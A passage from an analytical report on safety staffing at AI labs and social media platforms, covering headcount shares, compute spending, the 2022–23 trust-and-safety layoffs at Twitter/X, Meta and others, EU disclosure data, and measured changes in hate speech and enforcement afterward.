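|---|---|---|---|
| Technical safety researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, 2025 estimate | 85 | 11,000 employees | 0.8% |
| Olson's count | 373 | 11,000 employees | 3.4% |
| Olson's count plus safeguards (300 assumed) | 673 | 11,000 employees | 6.1% |
| The same plus security (300 assumed) | 973 | 11,000 employees | 8.8% |
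| The same plus contracted reviewers (2,000 assumed) | 2,973 | 13,000 employees and reviewers | 23% |
| Olson's count, if half are researchers | 187 | 2,200 researchers (assumed) | 8.5% |
| Olson's count, if all are researchers | 373 | 2,200 researchers (assumed) | 17% |

Someone arguing that labs neglect safety could cite the first row, and a lab's press office could cite the fifth. The narrow count in the first row is the closest to the number of people working on the long-term control of very capable models, although it probably misses many of them. Fraud or child abuse carried out with a chatbot is mainly the concern of the safeguards staff and contractors in the lower rows.

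Olson's comparison with a rounding error is reasonable under most of these definitions if it refers to a lab's whole budget. It is much weaker as a claim about researchers, because one safety researcher for every five or six others would be a substantial minority. These shares don't show whether a lab has enough protection.

### What headcount leaves out

Labs spend far more on computing power than on staff. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on computing and infrastructure and $3.152 billion on personnel, including share-based pay, according to EconoTimes, which cites the prospectus. One percent of that computing bill, about $89 million, would cover six months' salary for about 420 alignment researchers at the midpoint of the range Anthropic advertised in March. That is more than the 373 people in Olson's count for all four labs. Share grants would make the researchers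 considerably more expensive, but a small change in how a lab divides its computing power could still matter more than a large round of safety hiring.

Two labs with equally large safety teams may do very different amounts of safety research, because researchers who can't get enough computing power can't run large experiments. In 2023 OpenAI promised to set aside a fifth of its computing power for work on controlling very capable AI, a commitment that a headcount wouldn't show. Anthropic's total computing power isn't a good guide to its research either, since part of it is used to answer customers' requests. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) quotes an investor who puts the company's future computing commitments at $637 billion, while *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts them at roughly $800 billion. Neither figure shows how much of that computing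 power safety teams will be able to use.

Some protection relies mainly on computing and needs few staff. A second model can check far more conversations for signs of misuse than a team of analysts could read. If such a monitor added 2 percent to Anthropic's computing bill, it would cost about $179 million over six months, but only the few engineers who maintained it would appear in the headcount. A company that replaced analysts with a monitor could therefore spend more on protection while employing fewer safety staff. Whether users were better protected would depend on what the monitor missed.

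AI systems also do a growing share of research, so the number of human researchers is a less informative measure of how much safety work a lab does. Mowshowitz sees "closing the loop", or using AI to improve AI, as the core of Anthropic's business plan, and he reads its prospectus as saying that the company will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. If AI agents come to do most of a lab's research, the amount of safety work will depend largely on how the lab divides its computing power.

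Suppose a lab has 100 safety researchers and 900 capabilities researchers, who together direct 50,000 AI agents. If the safety team gets 2 percent of the agents, it has 1,100 of the 51,000 researchers and agents, or about 2 percent. If it gets 20 percent of the agents, its share of the total is also about 20 percent. An outside observer who counted only employees would put safety's share at 10 percent in both cases.

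Headcount doesn't show who can delay a release, either. David Robinson led the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches and would appear in almost any count of safety staff. Robinson left in 2026 and wrote in *The Atlantic* that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough", according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). Robinson said OpenAI's rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care, and blamed the company's culture rather than a missing rule. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. If Robinson is right, hiring more people to write safety reports would help little unless those people also had more time or the power to postpone a launch.

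People outside a safety team may have more authority over safety than anyone in it. According to Anthropic's prospectus, a trust whose members have no financial interest in the company can generally choose a majority of its board. The trustees are supposed to have expertise in areas including AI safety, national security and public policy. In principle, they could do more to change the company's direction than a hundred additional analysts. Mowshowitz doubts this, arguing that the founders will largely run Anthropic through a special share, that they can overrule the trust if employees support them, and that the trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety.

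Staff counts also don't measure how much misuse gets through. Fried reports from the prospectus that 5 to 7 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers who broke its policies or terms of service. Revenue for those months was about $33 billion, so violators paid the company roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. Some outside experts believe much of this was distillation, in which a rival queries a model an enormous number of times to train its own. Distillation hurts Anthropic more directly than it hurts the public, so the figure is a poor measure of public harm.

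The percentage does show that enforcement can cost a lab revenue as well as salaries, because closing a violator's account removes a paying customer, at least until someone else buys the freed computing power. A firm that ignored harm to outsiders would therefore have another reason to employ fewer analysts, except to catch violators who threaten its own business, such as distillers. The percentage is also hard to use as a measure of the analysts' performance, because Anthropic can report only the violations it knows about. A larger enforcement team might at first raise the percentage by finding violators a smaller team would have missed.

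## The trust-and-safety cuts of 2022–23 and platform staffing since

Large platforms hired heavily for trust and safety after the 2016 US presidential election, when they came under pressure over misinformation and online extremism. In *‘It’s an especially bad time’*, Duffy (2023) describes how several later dismissed some of those hires. The dismissals were part of a much larger wave of layoffs, in which technology companies cut more than 200,000 jobs between late 2022 and April 2023, according to Bloomberg Law's *Twitch Cuts in Safety, AI Ethics Raise Concerns Among Ex-Workers* (2023). Most departments lose people in a wave of that size, so a list of dismissed safety staff doesn't show that companies singled out safety teams.

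A fair comparison needs staff numbers, which the platforms were reluctant to give. At a Senate hearing in September 2022, the committee's chair pressed four social media companies to say how many people they had working full-time on trust and safety. All four refused, according to a news report on MediaWell, although Twitter mentioned a total of 2,200. Twitter later told an Australian regulator that the number had been 4,062 in October 2022. Twitter is unlikely to have nearly doubled its team in six weeks, so the two figures probably use different definitions.

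### Twitter under a new owner

Elon Musk bought Twitter for $44 billion in October 2022 and laid off about 3,700 of its roughly 7,500 employees in early November. Yoel Roth, who led trust and safety, said the layoffs had affected front-line moderators least. Musk tweeted that the company's commitment to moderation "remains absolutely unchanged". One employee quoted in Fortune (2022) expected the work to be a lot harder with so many colleagues gone.

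Roth reached a similar view within weeks. According to Reuters' *Twitter not safer under Elon Musk* (2022), Roth first tweeted that safety had improved by some measures. After resigning that month, Roth said that Twitter was not safer and no longer had enough staff for safety work.

Musk made further cuts at Twitter on 6 January 2023. *Twitter cuts workers addressing hate speech and trust and safety* (Wagner, 2023) reported at least a dozen dismissals in Dublin and Singapore, including the head of site integrity for the Asia-Pacific region. Workers on misinformation policy, global appeals and state media also lost their jobs. By then, about 5,000 of the company's 7,500 employees had left.

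Ella Irwin, Roth's successor, confirmed some cuts but disputed which areas they had hit. She said Twitter had merged teams under one leader, removed roles in areas without enough "volume" to justify them, and added staff for appeals. She also said that thousands of people worked on content moderation and that the company had not cut the teams doing that work daily, according to The Express Tribune's *Twitter further cuts staff overseeing global content moderation*.

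### What X told the Australian regulator

The best test of Irwin's account comes from Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner. In June 2023 it used its legal powers to demand staff numbers from Twitter, which Musk renamed X the following month. eSafety's *Basic Online Safety Expectations* (2024) gives the company's figures for the day before the takeover and for 31 May 2023.

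| Staff worldwide | 27 October 2022 | 31 May 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust and safety, including contractors | 4,062 | 2,849 | −30% |
| Trust-and-safety engineers | 279 | 55 | −80% |
| Moderators employed by the company | 107 | 51 | −52% |
| Contracted moderators | 2,613 | 2,305 | −12% |
| Public policy staff | 68 | 15 | −78% |

Contractors made up 96 percent of the moderators, and the company kept most of them, so the figures partly support Irwin. But more than half of the moderators on Twitter's own payroll left between the takeover and the end of May, although the January cuts may not have included them, as Irwin's statement implies. The company lost a much larger share of the engineers who build the moderators' tools and the software that detects abuse. In Australia, it lost its only trust-and-safety worker and all three of its public policy staff.

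It is unclear whether the global total of 4,062 includes moderators. For the Asia-Pacific region, X reported 111 trust-and-safety staff but 2,053 moderators, so the regional total must exclude most or all of the moderators. If the global total includes moderators, the number of other trust-and-safety staff fell from 1,342 to 493, or by 63 percent. If it excludes them, the combined number of moderators and other trust-and-safety staff fell from 6,782 to 5,205, or by 23 percent.

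X also disclosed that its median time to respond to user reports of hateful conduct rose from 10 to 12 hours for tweets and from 16 to 28 hours for direct messages. The company had no software to detect hateful conduct in direct messages and relied entirely on users to report it.

In eSafety's *Report reveals the extent of deep cuts to safety staff*, the commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, pointed out that responses had slowed as staff numbers fell. But the workload seems to have grown too. Australian users sent about 865,000 reports of hateful conduct in the nine months before the takeover and about 830,000 in the seven months after it, or roughly 23 percent more reports per day. If reports rose similarly elsewhere, responses would have slowed somewhat even with a full staff.

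These numbers come from X itself. Several of its answers were incorrect, incomplete or irrelevant when the deadline passed, and eSafety formally notified X that it had failed to comply. X supplied more information later. Still, it was answering a legal demand and had little reason to exaggerate its own cuts.

X has been less consistent elsewhere. When senators asked in January 2024 how many people had worked in trust and safety before the layoffs, chief executive Linda Yaccarino replied that the team had grown by 10 percent over the past year. A Santa Clara University commentary objects that this didn't answer the question, citing media reports that one trust-and-safety team had shrunk from about 230 people to about 20. X Corp.'s *Written Questions for Linda Yaccarino* (2024), sent to the Senate the following month, puts the number working on trust and safety and content moderation at about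 2,300. That is 19 percent below the May 2023 total, which is hard to reconcile with 10 percent growth unless X had changed whom it counted.

In the same answers, X said it planned to hire 100 moderation staff in Austin, Texas, and to rely less on contractors. Those hires would more than replace the 56 in-house moderators it had lost. A person familiar with trust and safety at X told Fortune (2024) that the extra staff would help, but that clear policies and good tools mattered more, and that the company had dismantled both since late 2022. The loss of four fifths of the engineers supports the point about tools.

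### Meta, Google, Twitch and Microsoft

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, cut 21,000 jobs in two rounds that began in November 2022. Before the second round, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that the company had hired many experts from outside engineering and now wanted "a more optimal ratio of engineers to other roles". Katie Paul of the Tech Transparency Project, a research group critical of the platforms, told Duffy that Meta was probably vague about which teams it would cut because those teams dealt with safety and security.

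Some safety projects did end. In late 2022, Meta's engineers had spent half a year building a tool that would let news agencies and other fact-checkers add comments at the top of questionable articles, and they were ready to launch it, according to AllSides' *Tech layoffs ravage the teams that fight online misinformation and hate speech* (2023). Shorenstein Center's *Information quality may decrease as companies cut back on trust and safety* reports that the layoffs ended the project. It also relays a judgement that Meta's layoffs had an "outsized effect" on trust and safety. NBC News' *Senate hearing highlights* (2024) reports that company filings listed 16 jobs in Instagram's well-being group and more than 100 related to trust and integrity. Zuckerberg told the Senate that the cuts were "across the board".

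Meta reported hardly any change in its safety and security staffing after 2022. In written answers to the Senate, Meta (2024) said the number of people working in these areas had risen from 10,000 to 20,000 by 2018, to 35,000 by 2020 and to over 40,000 by 2022, and was still around 40,000. The group includes security experts, systems engineers and content reviewers. About 15,000 are reviewers, including contractors and outsourced workers, according to a Meta statement quoted by Social Media Today.

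Meta's spending on safety and security fell from about $6 billion in 2022 to $5 billion in 2023, a drop of about a sixth, though both figures are heavily rounded. If the number of people really stayed the same, average spending per person fell from $150,000 to $125,000. This would happen if Meta had dismissed well-paid employees and kept or added lower-paid contractors, or if it had spent less on software and equipment.

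Google's largest known trust-and-safety cut was at Jigsaw, a unit that builds content moderation tools and studies threats to open societies. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reduced Jigsaw's workforce by at least a third in early 2023, according to PYMNTS.

Layoffs also reached contractors' employees. In January 2023, Meta's main moderation subcontractor in Africa said it was cutting 200 employees as it moved out of content review. These jobs would not appear in any count of Meta's layoffs. Meta may not have bought less moderation, since it could have given the same work to another contractor.

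Amazon's live-streaming platform, Twitch, dismissed about 15 percent of the staff who monitored abusive or illegal behaviour, former employees told Bloomberg Law. It also closed a new team for the ethics of its AI projects. One former employee told Duffy that Twitch had recently bought more outsourced capacity for handling users' reports, and that managers may therefore have felt safe cutting their own staff. The employee thought this was unwise, because outsourced reviewers respond to reports but don't plan ahead. Twitch's own team had been rewriting policies and had set up a safety advisory council.

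In March 2023, Microsoft cut its Ethics and Society team, which helped product developers apply the company's principles on responsible AI. Microsoft said it still had hundreds of people working on such issues, some of them in newer teams that had grown considerably.

### Were protective staff hit harder?

The relative cut is the share of protective staff who lost their jobs divided by the share of all staff who did. Twitter had cut about 67 percent of all staff by January 2023, and Social Media Today puts the eventual cut at around 80 percent. Because the eSafety figures run to the end of May, the table gives a range based on both percentages. Meta cut 21,000 of its roughly 87,000 employees, or 24 percent. Alphabet announced in January 2023 that it would cut about 12,000 jobs, or 6 percent of its staff.

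| Group | Protective cut | Company-wide cut | Relative cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter, all trust and safety | 30% | 67–80% | About 0.4 |
| Twitter, trust-and-safety engineers | 80% | 67–80% | 1.0–1.2 |
| Twitter, in-house moderators | 52% | 67–80% | 0.7–0.8 |
| Twitter, contracted moderators | 12% | 67–80% | Below 0.2 |
| Meta, safety and security | Small | 24% | Well below 1 |
| Google, Jigsaw only | At least a third | 6% | At least 5.5 |
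| Twitch, monitoring staff | 15% | Unknown | Unknown |

Twitter's trust-and-safety staff as a whole were therefore cut less heavily than the rest of the company. This holds even if the total of 4,062 excludes moderators, because the combined cut is then only 23 percent and the ratio drops to about 0.3. But the comparison makes Twitter look better than it should, because its trust-and-safety total includes contractors while the company-wide percentage covers only employees. Among employees, in-house moderators fared somewhat better than average, while safety engineers fared no better than average and possibly a little worse.

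Meta's figures have the same problem. "Over 40,000" and "around 40,000" would allow a fall from 42,000 to 38,000, a cut of just under 10 percent and a relative cut of about 0.4. But if only 5,000 of the 40,000 were Meta employees and 2,000 of those lost their jobs, the relative cut for employees in safety work would be about 1.7, and Meta could still say that around 40,000 people remained.

The filings reported by NBC News don't show whether Meta cut the affected groups disproportionately. They list about 116 jobs, or about 0.6 percent of the 21,000 that Meta cut. That share would be disproportionate only if the groups had made up less than 0.6 percent of Meta's employees, or about 480 people. Meta hasn't said how large the groups were, and the filings may not cover every job lost.

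Jigsaw has by far the highest ratio, but it was a small part of Google's protective work. It also made the news because it lost so many people, and a search for badly hit teams will always find some. If YouTube, which Google owns, lost few people from its much larger moderation operation, the ratio for all of Google's protective staff could be below 1. Microsoft's Ethics and Society team is an extreme case of the same problem, because dissolving a team always counts as a 100 percent cut. If the team had ten members and Microsoft had 300 people doing such work, the cut for the whole group would be about 3 percent.

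Whether Twitch cut its monitoring staff more deeply than its workforce as a whole depends on the share of the workforce it dismissed, which the former employees didn't give. A 15 percent cut in monitoring staff is 1.5 times the overall cut if Twitch dismissed a tenth of its workforce, and 0.75 times if it dismissed a fifth.

The figures fit the claim that companies largely kept the people who review posts every day and cut more deeply among those who build tools, write policy or study new risks. Irwin's remark about "volume" is consistent with this pattern. So is the theory of hard-to-measure work, since a moderator's decisions are much easier to count than the abuse that a clearer rule prevents. The figures don't support the broader claim that platforms generally dismissed protective staff first.

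### Why companies cut

Former staff and outside researchers have offered several explanations, and the details of who lost their jobs fit some better than others.

Platforms had grown very fast, which partly explains the cuts. Snap, which owns the messaging app Snapchat, gave the clearest figures in its written answers to the Senate, *Questions for the Record for Mr. Evan Spiegel* (2024).

| Year | Safety employees | Safety contractors | Safety budget | Share of revenue | Daily users |
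|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 79 | 684 | $39m | 2.3% | 205m |
| 2020 | 99 | 1,119 | $54m | 2.2% | 245m |
| 2021 | 148 | 2,903 | $131m | 3.2% | 300m |
| 2022 | 124 | 2,469 | $164m | 3.6% | 354m |
| 2023 | 163 | 2,063 | $135m | 2.9% | 400m |

Snap's safety staff quadrupled between 2019 and 2021, while its daily users grew by less than half. The number of safety staff then fell by 27 percent over two years but was still almost three times the 2019 level. The decline looks like a correction after a hiring boom. The 18 percent cut to the safety budget in 2023 is harder to explain, because revenue was flat and the number of users grew by 13 percent. In the earlier hiring example, weak revenue alone was no reason to cut protection.

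Snap changed its staff mix in the opposite direction from Twitter. In 2023 it cut contractors by 16 percent and increased its own safety employees from 124 to 163. A company can therefore reduce its total staff while investing more in specialists.

Twitter was also short of money. According to Wagner, Musk financed the purchase partly with almost $13 billion of debt, which cost around $1.5 billion a year in interest. That is about $4.1 million a day, roughly the $4 million a day that Musk said the company was losing. A firm that needs cash quickly saves far more by dismissing an engineer than by dismissing a contracted moderator. Financial pressure can therefore explain why so many safety engineers and so few contractors lost their jobs, even if the company had no particular hostility to safety.

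Some of Musk's other decisions make sense only as a change in what the company wanted from moderation. Twitter disbanded its Trust and Safety Council, a group of outside advisers, in December 2022. Musk had promised a new moderation council with "widely diverse viewpoints", but X told eSafety it had not replaced the old one with another advisory body. Twitter also reinstated 6,103 banned accounts, apparently in Australia alone, including 194 suspended for hateful conduct. X said it had carried out a risk assessment but had not placed these accounts under additional scrutiny. Neither decision can have saved much money, and reinstating banned users would tend to create more work for the remaining moderators.

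A new owner's views can't explain layoffs at companies that didn't change hands. Paul says Twitter gave the others "cover" by going first. That is possible, since a company that cuts after a rival attracts less criticism, but the timing alone doesn't show it, because interest rates and advertising budgets affected all the platforms at the same time.

The most reassuring explanation would be that software had replaced the staff, because users might then be as well protected as before. X made this case to the Senate. It said that in February 2023 it began sending fully automated reports of child sexual abuse material to the American clearing house for such reports, and submitted over 50,000 of them in a year. It suspended 12.4 million accounts for breaking its rules on child sexual exploitation in 2023, up from 2.3 million in 2022.

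However, people still produced most of X's reports. X Corp. says that after extra training, its moderators submitted an average of 64,000 reports a month between June and November 2023, ten times as many as before. That monthly average exceeds the roughly 50,000 automated reports X had sent in a year. X also identified only 18 hateful direct messages between January 2022 and May 2023, all from user reports rather than software. Twitter's cuts spared moderators more than safety engineers, the reverse of what would be expected if it planned to replace moderators with its own software. However, buying tools from outside, such as those from the child-protection organisation Thorn, may have reduced its need for engineers.

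The remaining explanation, and the one closest to underinvestment, is that executives placed a low value on the work. Katie Harbath, a former public policy director at Facebook, told Duffy that companies had built up their safety teams and "all they keep getting is criticized". She said leaders such as Zuckerberg might therefore ask whether the investment was worthwhile. Duffy suggests that the lack of new American laws may have emboldened companies to reconsider such spending. Jevin West of the University of Washington suspected that companies racing to release AI products didn't want teams slowing them down. A former Twitch employee said that responsible-AI work brought in no direct revenue, though cutting it could hurt the business later.

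These are opinions, some from people who lost their jobs or who study the harms platforms cause, but they match the theories set out earlier. A company that hired protective staff to avoid regulation and repair its reputation would have less reason to keep them if regulation hadn't come and its reputation hadn't recovered. The externality argument predicts deep cuts in those conditions. But a company that thought it had simply hired too many people would behave in much the same way, so the staff numbers are consistent with both explanations.

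Companies can also reduce the need for staff by dropping rules. Meta, X and YouTube abolished 17 policies against hate speech, harassment and misinformation between November 2022 and November 2023, according to a count cited by the Shorenstein Center. Staff cuts may also lead companies to drop rules, since a platform that has lost its misinformation team can no longer enforce a rule on misinformation.

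### Staffing under European disclosure rules

Better data became available in 2023, when the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) began to apply to the largest online platforms. These platforms must publish regular reports on their moderation. Maynard explains in a guide to the data that the standard form separates internal from external moderators and breaks them down by language. Platforms must also report how many decisions they made automatically and how accurate the software was.

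The early reports were hard to compare. TikTok reported 6,287 people dedicated to moderating content in the EU, while Meta described its worldwide team of 40,000. Social Media Today complained that it was unclear how many people Meta and X had assigned to Europe.

The language figures were more informative, because moderators can't judge posts they can't read. *Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms* combined the reported moderator counts of six platforms with separate estimates of how much users posted in each language, using data from summer 2023 to autumn 2024. X had no moderators for the national languages of 16 million of its EU users (14 percent), according to a summary in The Media Leader. The same was true for 8 million LinkedIn users (16 percent) and 7 million Snapchat users (7 percent). YouTube, Meta and TikTok covered nearly all the official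 EU languages.

Even among well-covered languages, platforms had fewer moderators relative to the amount of content for Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic than for English. This would make sense if companies gave priority to their most valuable advertising markets. The amount of harm alone would not obviously explain it, unless English posts were more often harmful or harder to judge. The study has no counts from before 2023, so it cannot show whether the layoffs created these gaps.

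TikTok cut its moderators for the EU by 41 percent, from 6,354 in October 2024 to 3,738 in the first half of 2026, according to Shopifreaks' *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU* (2026). The number had risen by 64 since the previous half-year, so the decline may have ended. But users grew faster than moderators over those six months, from about 180 million to 189 million, and there are now more than 50,000 users per moderator.

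TikTok's worldwide figures would hardly reveal the loss of 2,616 European moderators. In answers submitted after a hearing, the company gave the House of Representatives a total of "more than 40,000" people (TikTok, 2023). It gave the Senate the same number a year later, along with plans to spend more than $2 billion on trust and safety in 2024 (TikTok, 2024). The European loss would be less than 7 percent of 40,000, so rounding could easily hide it. For the same reason, the unchanged totals that Meta and TikTok gave Congress are weak evidence that staffing had not changed.

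Software is a more plausible explanation for these later cuts than for Twitter's. Models that can read text and recognise images have improved greatly since 2022, and Meta is handing most of its content moderation to software. If software has replaced TikTok's moderators, TikTok's DSA reports should show that a larger share of decisions is automated and that accuracy is at least as high as before. If accuracy has fallen, or TikTok takes action less often, the company has reduced protection as well as staff.

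Meta's moderation of content on Instagram in the EU also fell by 74 percent during 2025, according to the Danish organisation Digitalt Ansvar. A document from the Danish Ministry of Higher Education and Science attributes the fall to changes in Meta's policies and its approach to content. Better software alone would not cause such a drop, because a post that software removes still counts as moderated. If Meta now needs fewer reviewers in Europe, looser rules are likely to be part of the reason.

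## What happened on platforms after the cuts

Researchers studying whether the cuts left users worse off mostly looked at Twitter, because it had cut deepest and they could download its tweets in bulk until 2023. They mainly counted hate speech, which word lists and software can find. Fraud and child abuse are harder to measure from outside the company, so these studies cover only part of what trust-and-safety staff do.

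### Hate speech on Twitter

*Auditing Elon Musk's Impact on Hate Speech and Bots* (Hickey, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023) tracked tweets containing any of 49 hateful words, taken largely from the vocabulary of hate forums on Reddit. The researchers collected these tweets from five random five-minute periods on each day of 2022 and discarded the milder ones using Google's Perspective software, which scores how toxic a text is. Hateful tweets increased sharply after Elon Musk bought Twitter on 27 October, while tweets containing the ordinary word "thing" stayed stable. The researchers also followed 195 people who had posted hateful tweets in October or November. The hateful share of their tweets quadrupled immediately after the purchase, then fell, but still tended to reach levels above October's highest.

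An even larger figure came from the Network Contagion Research Institute, which tracks online extremism. It reported at the time that use of one racial slur had risen by nearly 500 percent within about twelve hours. *Did the Musk Takeover Boost Contentious Actors on Twitter?* (2022) cites the institute's post, which suggested that "bad actors" were testing Twitter's limits. A small group can produce a burst like that, and its size depends on which hours one compares. The burst came about a week before the mass layoffs, so the layoffs can't have caused it.

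Over longer periods, use of what appears to be the same slur rose much less. *X-posing Free Speech* (Arun, Chhatani and colleagues, 2024) found an increase of 83 percent over a month, and *X under Musk's leadership* (Hickey, Fessler and colleagues, 2025) found an increase of 42 percent over seven months.

Arun and colleagues collected about a million tweets: every English tweet, excluding retweets, that contained any of 32 slurs in the month before and the month after the purchase. They report a 33 percent increase in such tweets, but the daily averages they give rose only 9 percent, from 15,337 to 16,658, and these averages match the size of the whole collection. The 33 percent may be an average of the increases for each slur, which would give a rare slur as much weight as a common one.

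The 2025 study by Hickey and colleagues is the strongest of these, mainly because its data cover January 2022 to June 2023. They used nearly the same method as in 2023 but dropped one common insult that often wasn't aimed at any identity group. When they checked 100 of the remaining posts by hand, 91 were clearly harmful.

| Estimated weekly average | Before the purchase | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
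| Hateful posts | 2,179 | 3,246 | +49% |
| With a homophobic slur | 1,310 | 1,737 | +33% |
| With a racist slur | 579 | 822 | +42% |
| With a transphobic slur | 115 | 418 | +263% |
| Likes on hateful posts | 4,158 | 7,066 | +70% |
| Ordinary posts | 17.0m | 18.4m | +8% |

Hateful posts increased by about 38 percent relative to ordinary posts. One week in April 2023, when a beer advertisement featuring a transgender woman set off a boycott, accounts for part of the total, but the number of hateful posts rose by 44 percent even without that week.

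Musk had said that views of hate speech were falling. Hickey and colleagues had no view counts from before the purchase, so they used likes instead. Likes per post rose by 13 percent for hateful posts and 7 percent for ordinary ones, so most of the extra likes on hateful posts came from an increase in the number of those posts. The growth in total likes on ordinary posts is less certain, because the paper gives it as 4 percent in one place and 24 percent in another, and its weekly averages imply 32 percent.

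These results are based on only about 3,000 hateful posts, all in English. Hickey and colleagues make no claim about what caused the increase, which began shortly before Musk took over. They suggest that users may have expected looser moderation because Musk had promised it, and they note that the American midterm elections took place during the same period.

Twitter had removed little hate speech even before the cuts. For *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) drew samples from all 375 million public tweets posted during 24 hours in September 2022, and native speakers labelled 540,000 of them. Five months later, about 80 percent of the hateful tweets were still online. After adjusting for other differences, hateful tweets were hardly more likely to disappear than neutral ones, while scams were 29 percentage points more likely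 to disappear and adult content 17 points. Calls for violence were about as likely to disappear as other hateful tweets. Musk owned Twitter for most of those five months, but the old moderation team stayed for roughly the first month and did not promptly remove even the most obvious violent hate. Tonneau and colleagues therefore attribute the weak enforcement mainly to that team.

The researchers also simulated how much exposure to hate different numbers of moderators could prevent. Software could not reliably decide which tweets were hateful, but when it ranked tweets by how likely they were to be hateful, about half of the hateful ones were in the top 3.2 percent, so moderators could start there. With the number of moderators X reported in late 2023, this approach would prevent an average of 24.5 percent of users' exposure to hate in six languages. Preventing 80 percent of exposure in English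 would cost about 1.3 percent of revenue, or $66 million a year at Twitter's 2021 revenue of $5.08 billion.

### What advertisers did

In the economic models described earlier, lost advertising is one of the main ways lax moderation can cost a platform money. Twitter earned $4.5 billion from advertising in the year before the purchase, according to Techdirt's *SpaceX’s IPO Filing Shows Elon’s Twitter ‘Business Genius’ Was A Fantasy*. In 2025, X and Musk's AI company xAI, both now part of SpaceX, had combined revenue of $3.2 billion from all sources. Even if all of that had come from advertising on X, it would be a drop of 29 percent, and the actual drop is larger because the total includes revenue from xAI's chatbot, Grok. X's advertising revenue has started to recover, growing by $116 million in 2025.

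Marketers also came to see X as risky for their brands. In a 2024 survey by the research company Kantar, only 4 percent of marketers thought advertisements on X were safe for brands, compared with 39 percent for Google.

X therefore lost at least $1.3 billion a year in advertising. If weaker moderation caused even 5 percent of that loss, avoiding that part would have paid for the 80 percent reduction in exposure to English-language hate that Tonneau and colleagues simulated. But advertisers had other reasons to leave. Apple, Disney and other large companies paused their advertising in November 2023 after Musk endorsed an antisemitic post, which no moderation team would have prevented.

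*Auditing the Compliance and Enforcement of Twitter's Advertising Policy* (2023) also documents an increase in advertisements for adult content, which Twitter's policy generally prohibited. It attributes the increase to lax enforcement and a lack of moderation staff. However, Twitter also began to allow some adult products that it had previously banned. A platform that has lost its large advertisers may be more willing to accept such business, so lost revenue may also have led Twitter to weaken its rules.

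### Facebook without its reviewers

In March 2020, Facebook sent its content reviewers home because of the pandemic and relied more on software for several months. It did not generally loosen its rules, so this period is a much closer test of the effect of staffing alone.

The results differed greatly by type of content. In *Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020*, Rosen (2020) says the company had fewer reviewers and so acted on less suicide and self-harm material on Facebook and Instagram, and on less child nudity and sexual exploitation on Instagram. Facebook's actions against self-harm content fell from 1.7 million in the first quarter of 2020 to 911,000 in the second, according to Gizmodo's *Facebook Says Covid-19 Shutdowns Hurt Its Ability to Fight Suicide, Self-Injury*. The earlier drop, from 5 million in the last quarter of 2019 to 1.7 million, can't be mainly due to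 missing reviewers, since they worked normally for most of the first quarter.

Actions against harmful content recovered once some reviewers had returned. *Community Standards Enforcement Report, November 2020* (Rosen, 2020) shows that Instagram's actions against self-harm content rose from 277,400 in the second quarter to 1.3 million in the third, and those against child nudity and exploitation rose from 481,000 to 1.0 million. Software improvements may account for part of the increase.

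Facebook's actions against hate speech, by contrast, rose from 9.6 million to 22.5 million in the quarter when most reviewers were away, because the company had expanded its automatic detection. Software could therefore replace many hate speech reviewers, at least as measured by the number of posts removed, but moderating self-harm and child exploitation content still depended heavily on people. Users had few chances to appeal during those months, so the larger number of removals may include many mistakes.

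These figures count what Facebook removed, not what users saw. Self-harm posts might have become rarer or more common during the pandemic for other reasons. The company also prioritized the most harmful material, so the posts it missed were probably milder on average than the ones it caught. Still, removals fell when the reviewers left and rose when they returned, which is better evidence that staffing affected removals than a drop alone would be.

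### Meta with looser rules

In January 2025, Meta loosened its rules and its automatic enforcement without announcing a comparable cut in safety staff. For less serious violations, it would mostly wait for users to report a post before acting. Meta said it made the changes because it had been removing too much content. It estimated that one or two of every ten removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes.

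Meta says in *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) that it halved such mistakes in the United States within a few months. It also tracks prevalence, the estimated share of views that go to content that breaks its rules. Prevalence stayed about the same for most kinds of content, but it rose from 0.06–0.07 percent to 0.07–0.08 percent for bullying on Facebook, and it rose more for violent and graphic content.

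| Quarter | Violent and graphic content, share of views on Facebook | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| Early 2025 | About 0.09% | More sharing, and efforts to reduce mistakes |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely reviewer training and labelling |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjusted automatic detection |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

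The share roughly tripled in a year and a half, though it remained small. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) attributes a further rise that spring to the changes made to reduce mistakes, an unusually direct admission that looser enforcement exposed users to more violent material. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) attributes that quarter's rise largely to changes in how reviewers label the samples used to measure prevalence, so part of the tripling may be an artefact of labelling.

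Better automatic detection reduced violent content in late 2025, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) shows that violent content had risen again by mid-2026, while nudity on Facebook had fallen because the company used large language models to close gaps in enforcement. About 91 percent of Facebook's removals were correct by then.

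Prevalence is also a poor measure of the effect of a rule change, because it counts only what the current rules prohibit. SMEX, a digital rights organisation, argues that for this reason Meta's figures probably understate less serious harm. If Meta allowed half of what it used to call hate speech and prevalence stayed the same, users would be seeing twice as much hate speech by the old definition.

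The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, avoided that problem by applying one definition throughout. It used language models to classify nearly 8 million Facebook comments aimed at 100 members of Congress in the six months before and after the change. Headlines focused on the counts, and The Star's *Watchdog* (2026) reported that violent threats had quadrupled. But the sample also grew, from 2.2 million to 5.6 million comments, according to Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold*. The table combines its figures with totals for all abuse from ASIS International, an association of security professionals.

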